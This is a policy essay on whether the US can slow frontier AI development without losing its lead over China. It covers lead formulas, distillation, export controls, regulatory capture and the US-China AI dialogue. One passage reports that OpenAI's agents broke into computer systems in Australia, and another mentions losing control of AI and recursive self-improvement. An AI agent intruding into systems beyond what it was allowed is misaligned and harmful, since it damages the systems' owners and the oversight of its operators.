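The producer prefers the treaty when q is above one-half. The lawsuit raised q, which made having no treaty worse for the companies, so nobody had to persuade them that regulation was good. In Putnam's terms, this enlarged the American win-set.

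Something similar could happen with AI. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have called for AI legislation, though the White House may resist it. Companies that expect strict American rules have a reason to want the same rules in China. They could also lower q by backing a weak federal law that blocks stronger state laws.

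The comparison fails in several ways. DuPont could hope to sell substitutes for CFCs, but no company has a proven safe substitute for a dangerous frontier model. A lead in CFCs gave no country military power. Governments could estimate CFC production from a limited number of chemical plants, but a company can change what it trains inside a data centre without outward sign.

China's position is also very different from what it was under the Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries a ten-year delay. China joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to help pay for the switch away from CFCs. Washington could not offer a ten-year delay to a country whose models are months behind its own. The Protocol's members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to threaten. The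 Reagan administration pressed other governments for the treaty, while the Trump administration has opposed even a domestic slowdown.

### Regulatory capture and racing while asking for rules

Sacks and other critics fear that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers would let established companies shut out newcomers who can't afford as many lawyers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also asks who would oversee officials with the power to switch off an AI.

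Exempting smaller companies only partly answers this, because an ambitious small company would face the full burden just as it reached the frontier. But a wait that applies to much more capable models burdens the leading company most, whereas a law that only required paperwork would suit established companies much better. The danger of capture therefore depends on which of the five principles Congress adopts, and the most burdensome are the least likely to pass.

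Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's role as well as his proposals. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants others to slow down, and that it boasted of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei has since agreed in part, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

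Sceptics made a similar complaint in June, after Anthropic called for a pause within days of filing for its share sale. Scientific American reported that such warnings can look like business strategy when they come from a company that is still racing. But a company that races while asking for rules is not necessarily insincere, because the payoffs in the repeated game give it a reason to do both. For the same reason, Anthropic's own 14-day wait can be much shorter than the one it wants Congress to impose on everyone.

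Lobbying is a better test, because supporting a strong bill does not let a rival get ahead. Anthropic has done poorly on it so far. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft in October. Common Dreams says the draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's five principles would do nearly the opposite. Bullock suggests somebody write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic backs it. Amodei's proposals have so far had a "chilly reception" outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

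### Asking for China's help while cutting off its chips

Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety and also wants to deny it advanced hardware. Anthropic has written that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his idea of cooperation as mainly an alliance of democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies. Chinese officials who read these proposals could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wants them to accept second place permanently.

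One reply is that rivals can compete and still agree on particular dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons while restricting trade with each other. Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents, and neither country had to give up chips or models to get it.

Another possible reply is that chip controls give Washington something to bargain with. They could enlarge China's win-set by making China worse off without a deal, but only if China expects an agreement to bring relief. If Washington keeps the controls whatever Beijing agrees to, they hurt China equally with or without a deal and give Beijing no added reason to sign. Amodei's case for keeping the controls therefore rests mainly on preserving the lead, and he has to accept that doing so may make Chinese restraint harder to obtain.

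### The charge that pacing is too weak

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the United States had comprehensive federal regulation. Common Dreams quotes Sanders comparing the situation to driving towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

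Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks Amodei's proposed waiting periods would still allow progress to accelerate dramatically. He is at least partly right. If a company can build a successor in four months with its newest model's help, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to about seven months. If automation then cut the building time to one month, the cycle would shrink to about four months. The wait therefore limits companies to about four generations a year, however fast AI becomes, but it doesn't limit how much more capable each generation is. Only Amodei's fifth principle could do that, and he has not proposed a threshold.

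Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that thresholds would work either. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case approval would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their objection also applies to Altman and Brockman's demand for proof of safeguards. A strict regulator could answer it by blocking any model that the company couldn't show to be safe with strong evidence. But if Westover and Sheffield are right that the danger can't be reliably judged, that regulator would have to block most new frontier models, and pacing would in effect become a pause.

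Amodei's objection about authoritarian states applies most strongly to the Sanders-Casar bill. An American law can stop companies that train or sell models in the United States, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from training one in China. Congress has made little progress on AI legislation, so a pause that lasted until it passed comprehensive rules might be long enough to erase the American lead. The bill's supporters can reply that a lead is worth little if nobody can control the resulting systems.

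The bill could change the bargaining even if it never becomes law. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy supported worldwide limits once it feared stricter American ones. If AI companies begin to fear a ban, those that now resist Amodei's five principles may come to prefer them.

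## The case that one country can slow down and keep its lead

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argued that American restraint would slow Chinese developers too, because much of their progress comes from fast-following. They distil American models, buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and sometimes steal secrets. The fear that a pause would erase the American lead depends on Chinese developers keeping their usual speed without new American models to learn from. If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with Beijing.

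Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and who slows down when the boat does.

### A formula for the lead

Let L again be the lead at the start, and let d be the length of the slowdown in months. Let s be the leader's speed and f the follower's, each as a share of normal speed. (In the companies' game, f stood for the loss to a foreign rival.) Then

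lead left = L − (f − s)d.

Suppose the United States is 7 months ahead and its companies stop completely for 4 months, so s is 0. If Chinese developers keep their normal speed, f is 1 and the lead shrinks to 3 months. If the lack of new American models halves their speed, f is 0.5 and the lead shrinks to 5 months.

The earlier limit on a complete stop, (L − m)/c, used c for the follower's speed and m for the smallest lead a policymaker would accept. If the leader may also slow down only partly, the limit becomes

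d = (L − m)/(f − s),

as long as f is larger than s. If Chinese developers slow down as much as American ones, the lead does not shrink and the formula sets no limit. With L at 7 and m at 4, the results are:

| American speed (s) | Chinese speed (f) | Lead after 4 months | Longest slowdown that keeps 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 months | 6 months |
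| 0.5 | 0.75 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 months | No limit |

A lower f therefore enlarges the American win-set even if nobody in Washington changes their mind about how much of the lead to protect. Researchers can estimate L by comparing published models, but f is much harder to estimate because American developers have never all slowed down long enough for researchers to see how Chinese developers respond.

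### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on an index of overall capability and measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk starts from this figure but thinks the true American lead is about two months longer, because the comparison uses public release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

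Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this average isn't directly comparable with the seven-month one, which covers a different set of models and goes back to 2023. The gap may also have narrowed since then. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

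The length of the lead also depends on how it is measured. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap equals almost seven months of average progress. But because the frontier advances in jumps, an open model that is 8 points behind today's best closed model can still match the best one from four months ago.

Other estimates vary with the tests and the date. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and the gap widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap was fairly steady. In June, David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's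 AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), but a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. After Washington restricted Chinese access to rented chips in November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that a gap of three to six months might grow to nine. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, a four-month American pause would erase a four-month lead but leave five months of a nine-month lead.

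### How much comes from computing power and how much from copying?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China would be about 13 months behind without distillation, according to ChinaTalk. It bases this on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past and on the top American developers having about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to Epoch AI's average. The match is reassuring, but it could also occur if both estimates were wrong by similar amounts in the same direction.

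If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, or 3.25 months for each of its four doublings. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports the same estimate and compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. A fourfold increase is two doublings, or 6.5 months, so the figures are at least consistent.

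The ratio of 16 is uncertain. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security gave the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in October 2025 and China 14 percent, a ratio of about 5. At 3.25 months per doubling, that ratio would predict a lead of nearly eight months, which would leave little for distillation to explain. The two ratios measure different things, because a country's top developers can use only part of its total capacity. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A Chinese company can concentrate its scarce chips on one large model.

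The estimate for distillation rests on even less evidence. The institute relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Hindustan Times describes one such experiment, in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Distillation can clearly work well, but this experiment did not test a large model learning from a foreign competitor's.

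There is still good reason to expect a substantial benefit from preventing distillation. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on the resulting answers without spending computing power on all the failed attempts. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, notes that once one Chinese developer acquires an ability this way, others can distil it from that developer's model. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, also in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to the institute's result.

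Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's steady lag of a few months fits repeated copying better than independent invention. The lag is weak evidence of copying, because it could also arise if computing power grew at the same rate in both countries. Still, the institute, which takes a hard line on China, accepts the main premise of the case for slowing down, that Chinese developers depend on American progress.

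### From months of lead to speed

The institute's estimate is in months of lead, so it has to be converted to a speed for use in the formula. Suppose fast-following always closes a share h of the gap that would exist if Chinese developers relied only on their own resources. If that gap is 13 months and h is 0.5, the actual lead is 6.5 months. During an American stop, the Chinese developers' own work shortens the 13-month gap by one month every month. The actual lead therefore shrinks by half a month every month, so f is 1 − h, or 0.5.

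If fast-following were instead worth a fixed 6.5 months whatever American companies did, the lead would shrink by a full month every month, and f would be 1. That is less plausible during a long stop, because a follower can't copy abilities that the leader hasn't developed.

But copying takes time. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* observes that Chinese equivalents tend to appear four to six months after a new American model. Suppose the delay is five months, and American companies have a seven-month lead and stop for four months. Chinese developers still have earlier American models to learn from, so they keep their normal speed and the lead falls to three months. A month after American companies resume, Chinese developers run short of new models to copy and work at half speed for four months, which brings the lead back to five months.

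The pause shortens the United States' lead by as much as 4 months before the loss settles at 2. A policymaker who will never let the lead fall below 4 months would reject the pause, even though the United States would end up with a 5-month lead.

### Slowing research or delaying releases

Limits on research slow the growth of capabilities themselves. A government could restrict the computing power that companies use, or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

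Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so a large cut in computing power shortens the lead by a smaller proportion. If American companies gave up half of their computing power, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would fall from 16 to 8, and the lead without fast-following would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If Chinese developers still recovered half of that lead through fast-following, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9. This would be a one-off loss only if American computing power then grew as quickly as before. Under a fixed ceiling on American computing power, the United States would lose more of its lead each month as China added chips.

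A ban on automated research would work more gradually. Suppose such research supplies a third of American progress, so that banning it reduces s to about 0.67. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a year of the ban would shorten the American lead by 4 months. If they slowed down by half as much as the Americans, the lead would shrink by 2 months.

Companies that only delay releasing finished models keep improving their models in private, so ChinaTalk does not count such a delay as pacing. The leader's speed s stays at 1, while Chinese developers lose access to new models they could distil. If their speed halved for six months, a 7-month lead in capability would grow to 10 months.

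Customers would see the American lead shrink. If American companies held every model back for an extra six months, their best model on sale would be only 4 months ahead of the Chinese one, even though their true lead would be 10 months. If fast-following contributed nothing (f = 1), the true lead would remain at 7 months and the public lead would fall to 1. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would gain all the sales American companies lost.

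Release delays therefore protect the lead better than research limits do, but they do not reduce the dangers inside laboratories. They also give spies longer to steal a model before its release. A thief who copied the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, would close the gap at once without having to distill the model.

### The cost of ordinary safety rules

Most safety laws are much less demanding than either kind of slowdown. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander considered bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic dangers and report what they find. He estimated that testing would cost about $25 million, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a future GPT-6.

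That is at most a thousandth of the training cost. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1 percent, and he allowed another 1 percent for later demands such as outside audits. If the United States starts with ten times China's computing power, a 2 percent cost leaves it with the equivalent of about 9.8 times. Alexander equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

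The conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. At 3.25 months per doubling, rules that raised the cost of training by 10 percent would shorten the lead by about two weeks, and rules that doubled it would shorten the lead by 3.25 months. Alexander thinks chip exports matter far more, citing a projection that large sales to China could cut the American advantage in new computing power to about twofold.

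But Alexander was estimating the cost of testing and disclosure. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days takes up time that a company cannot recover by buying more chips, and a power to block training runs could set a company back further. Alexander's figures are a good answer to someone who opposes a safety test because of competition with China, but they do not show that the United States can pause and keep its lead.

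### What if Chinese developers can no longer copy?

A model's full reasoning is particularly useful for distillation, and OpenAI and Anthropic now hide it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says testers who tried to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent.

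The effects may already be visible in China. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that losing distilled data would probably soon affect post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks and produces many of the smaller updates. Losing rented computing power would most affect the large pretraining runs behind each new flagship model, he said.

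This supports the claim that Chinese developers relied on American models. It also weakens the reason to expect them to slow down when American companies do, since a pause can't deprive them of models they already can't copy. Once they had adjusted, f would return to 1, and each month of a complete American stop would shorten the American lead by a month.

But the lead would be larger by then. With h at 0.5, the United States has a lead of 6.5 months and can stop for 5 months while keeping a lead of 4. With h at 0 and the full lead of 13 months, it could stop for 9 months. The case for slowing down can therefore still hold after distillation ends, but only once the gap has had time to widen.

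Distillation may not end so soon. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards, and ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Even when Claude's reasoning is hidden, a developer can see the code it writes and the tools it uses. A Chinese company can run that code to check that it works and then train on it.

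### Overtaking, leaking controls and self-improvement

The water-skier comparison fails during a long stop because a skier can't keep moving without the boat, while Chinese companies do their own research. If fast-following halves a 13-month gap, a complete 13-month American stop closes it. Chinese developers would then have nothing left to copy, but their own research could put them ahead.

Some Chinese executives worry that copying makes it harder to surpass the leader. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July that distillation could keep closing the gap but that it would be difficult to "truly surpass" the leader that way, according to a paraphrase in the Chinese outlet LatePost. He barred ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models, although the ban was already causing it to fall behind. ByteDance can accept the delay because it has other income.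 If more companies followed its example, China would follow more slowly at first but might later become a more dangerous competitor.

One reply is that American companies could resume work before a competitor caught up. They could also copy Chinese advances. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the US government would have to notice the competitor in time. Chinese companies now release their models quickly, but one about to take the lead might keep its best model secret.

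Export controls are another weak point, since Chinese developers' speed depends partly on American hardware. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese developers get access to these chips mainly by renting them abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, carrying hard drives of training data in their suitcases, to use about 300 servers they had rented there. The November rule aims to restrict such rentals, but Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe. A cap on American developers could make the problem worse by freeing chips that data-centre owners would want to rent to someone else.

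Enforcement can still make a difference. After Malaysia, under American pressure, began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations has argued that closing every loophole would give the United States a lead of years, compared with the 13 months the Institute for Progress expects from the present advantage in computing power. The longer lead depends on how good Chinese chips become. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

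Recursive self-improvement is a harder objection to answer because it would change the speeds in the formula. Suppose a model above a certain level doubles the speed of research. If Chinese developers reached that level while American companies had completely stopped, f could rise from 0.5 to 1, and each further month of the stop would use up twice as much of the lead. The minimum lead would have to be large enough that Chinese developers stayed below that level until the stop ended. In ChinaTalk's view, programming is the area where China has copied most and come closest to the United States. Programming is also the ability most needed for automated AI research.

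Researchers at Chinese companies have suggested that self-improvement may require sophisticated infrastructure that companies dependent on distillation will lack. A shortage of chips would also slow self-improvement, because automated researchers need computing power to run their experiments. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China steals American methods and model weights but still trails by three to six months through 2028, mainly for lack of computing power. The American companies are racing in that scenario, however. If they stopped, a lead of that size would allow a short pause at most.

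## The case that Washington and Beijing must agree first

American companies can pause without falling behind China only until their lead runs out. Washington must then either let them resume or persuade China to stop too. People who want restraint to last longer therefore look for an agreement between the two governments.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would make a pause between American companies easier to keep, because they would no longer lose customers to Chinese competitors. It would also address the danger that a Chinese developer close to the frontier could cause a disaster even if every American company paused, which no American law can prevent.

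Before the United States and China held their first AI talks in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, gave another reason to start with governments. It argued that key groups might not engage with pacing until the American or Chinese government called it a priority, or at least a possibility. It thought a deal would have to serve both countries' interests but would not require them to trust each other.

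### An offer backed by a threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want a deal that binds both countries, and they think the United States must be prepared to threaten China with throttling to get it, either of trade in general or only of the chips and rented computing power that Chinese developers need.

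If they are right about China, a joint pause of equal length is a poor offer because it freezes the American lead. The two pauses could instead differ in length. If American companies stop for a months and Chinese companies for b, and both otherwise work at normal speed, then

lead left = L − (a − b).

Suppose American companies lead by 7 months, Washington wants to keep at least 4 months of that lead, and Beijing wants it cut by at least 2. The American pause must then be 2 to 3 months longer than the Chinese one, so the governments could agree on 6 months for American companies and 4 for Chinese ones. If the president insists on keeping all 7 months, no agreement can satisfy both governments.

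The threat matters because Beijing compares any offer with having no deal. Suppose Chinese leaders value continued racing at 4, a deal that narrows the gap at 3 and a deal that freezes it at 2, and that throttling would reduce the value of racing by 3. If they think Washington would carry out the threat with probability q, refusing is worth 4 − 3q to them. They accept the freeze only if q is above two-thirds, but they accept the narrowing deal if q is above one-third. So the threat doesn't have to be as credible if the offer is better.

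An American threat to throttle may lack credibility because China can retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that China controls roughly 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and restricted their export in 2025. It also argues that supply chains absorbed much of the shock of earlier American tariffs by rerouting. If throttling hurt the United States more than it helped, Beijing could refuse and expect Washington to back down.

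Both governments are also using trade threats for other purposes. In late November the Trump administration announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could double the rate if trade talks collapsed, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Beijing then imposed export controls on certain advanced robots. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and China has suspended its ban on selling gallium and other critical minerals to the United States only until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). If Washington uses its tariff leverage to win concessions on soybeans or minerals, it can't use that leverage again for AI.

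A deal won this way might also reward threats. Beijing could learn to demand chips by threatening to withhold minerals, or speed up its AI programme so that it could demand more in return for stopping. This objection is strongest against broad trade threats. A threat limited to chips is easier to justify, because chips are an input to the activity that the deal would restrict, and Washington could make restoring supplies conditional on China keeping its side of the deal. But the restored chip supplies would help China race faster if the deal later collapsed.

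### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Threats would matter less if both governments wanted to stop anyway. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues work out when they would. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The winner's system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused.

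A safe victory is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe. Racing also improves a state's odds of winning. At the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, racing while an equally capable rival pauses raises a state's chance of victory from 50 to about 82 percent.

The choice then depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good victory is. When the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low, the paper's formulas give these results:

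| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause, depending on trust | C above 8.9 |
| 90 percent | C below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | C above 3.7 |

Between equals, a joint pause becomes possible once catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, but each state must expect the other to keep to it. This middle case resembles the stag hunt. When one state is far ahead, it can risk stopping first, but the laggard may see that as its only chance to overtake. A smaller prize makes pausing easier: if the prize, W, falls to 0.7, the two thresholds for equals fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less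 likely to decide the contest.

The word "moratorium" is slightly misleading here, because a state that pauses in this model still competes, only more slowly and safely, and one of the two states eventually wins. A laggard with a 10 percent chance of winning therefore accepts probable defeat when it pauses. It does so if C is above 3.7, so a sufficiently frightened state can accept second place. Goldstein and Salib's premise about China implies that Chinese leaders are not that frightened, or that they do not trust an American winner to be safe.

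Roussel and colleagues argue that fear is growing. They cite polls in which most Americans say they worry about AI, the safety institutes that several governments have founded, and the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. This is good evidence about researchers and the American public, but much weaker about the two leaders who would have to sign an agreement. Trump calls the danger a hoax, which puts his C near zero, and Bessent's warning that nothing else would matter if China won puts his W near 1. In the model, both beliefs favour racing.

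*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from a situation much like the one Bessent fears but reaches the opposite conclusion. As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, a race to superintelligence maximises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. If the first superintelligence would give its owner permanent military dominance, a government about to lose the race has a strong reason to sabotage its rival's data centres, or even attack them.

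The risk that the losing state will start a war is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the race is winner-takes-all. It is less serious for someone who expects AI to bring a large but ordinary advantage, because the loser then has less reason to fight. The loser would also have to notice in time that it was losing. Even if restraint is best for both states, each still needs some assurance that the other is restraining itself.

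### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Bessent the American one, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later listed the dialogue among ten outcomes of the talks, alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports. Including AI in the trade talks makes it easier to link the two, as Goldstein and Salib's approach may require, but it also means the AI dialogue could end if the trade truce collapses.

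Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which agree on substance. The countries would establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. But the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council used "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by November", and the State Council expected it "in November".

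The leaders also described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but neither leader proposed a limit on capability.

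When a reporter asked in October about the date of the next meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry referred the question to the department in charge (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, then reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November. As of 4 December, there seems to be no public report that the meeting took place and no official text from it. It may have been held privately or postponed, but without a published outcome, outsiders cannot tell whether the incident channel works.

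Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China's foreign ministry gave a more general account, which mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Washington has not explained whether a person must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

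Trump also said after the meeting that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He had just rejected "any form of globalist regulation" in the same city. The remarks are compatible if he wants each country to write its own rules. The American win-set could then include parallel national rules but no international regulator.

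### Three deals and who could block them

The governments could seek a deal on incident reporting, testing standards or limits on AI development. Chinese officials deliberate in private, so the table's list of possible opponents in Beijing is inferred from their interests.

| Deal | Who in Washington could block it | Who in Beijing could block it | Must companies comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Security agencies and companies with weaknesses to hide; Congress, if reporting needs a law | Security agencies and companies, for the same reasons | Yes, because governments can't report what they don't know |
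| Shared testing standards | The president, if a standard looks like foreign regulation; Congress, if it needs a law | Regulators, if a common standard interferes with Chinese content controls | No for exchanging methods, yes for compulsory tests |
| A limit on training or self-improvement | The president, the Senate if it is a treaty, companies and investors | Xi, if it fixes China in second place; ministries and companies that rely on rapid progress | Yes, fully |

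**Incident reporting** is the only one of the three deals that both governments have endorsed in principle, but they could still fail to agree on the details. Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country, as OpenAI's agents had done in Australia. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff the line on each side.

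A government that finds foreign AI agents in its power grid has to decide quickly whether it is under attack. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation, but whoever gave it would be admitting that a company had lost control of its agents, and might reveal how they got in. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, carried by Wallstreetcn, the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian calls for rules on what each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Consequences for failing to report are likely to be the hardest to agree on, since each side would have to let the other judge its conduct.

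A similar military agreement shows how a government can delay a modest deal that it supports. American and Chinese officers have been working on a memorandum to prevent accidents between their forces, but disagreements inside the American administration have slowed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Officials can do this without imposing new duties on companies, which makes it easy to ratify but limits its effect. Gilad Abiri, who has criticised the competition to deregulate, goes further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), where he proposes that the next talks discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

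Compulsory tests would fit more easily within the American win-set if China required them too. If both countries made their companies spend an extra month testing each model, a seven-month lead would stay at seven months, and neither country's companies would gain customers from the other's delay. Someone who opposes a safety test because of competition with China should find it hard to object to one that China also requires. China already requires security assessments, so its companies might have to adjust less than American ones. The governments would still have to decide which dangers to test for, and security agencies may not want to share methods that reveal which weaknesses they look for.

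Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA. He also said that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That makes it harder to agree on a limit on training or self-improvement, because the United States wants to protect its lead and China still hopes to win.

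Even an identical rule could affect the two countries differently. Suppose both make companies wait three months before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. If new models would double the speed of research in the United States but raise it by only a quarter in China, American companies would lose three months of progress during each wait and Chinese companies about three weeks. The American lead would shrink by more than two months each time. Beijing could accept the rule because it narrows the gap, and Washington would reject it for the same reason. A shorter wait for American companies would protect their lead, but Beijing would recognise that such a rule kept China in second place.

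### Promises a government may be unable to keep

A dispute over chips in November showed how hard it can be to tell cheating from poor coordination within a government. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry said the rules broke understandings between the two presidents. But Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted (*China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

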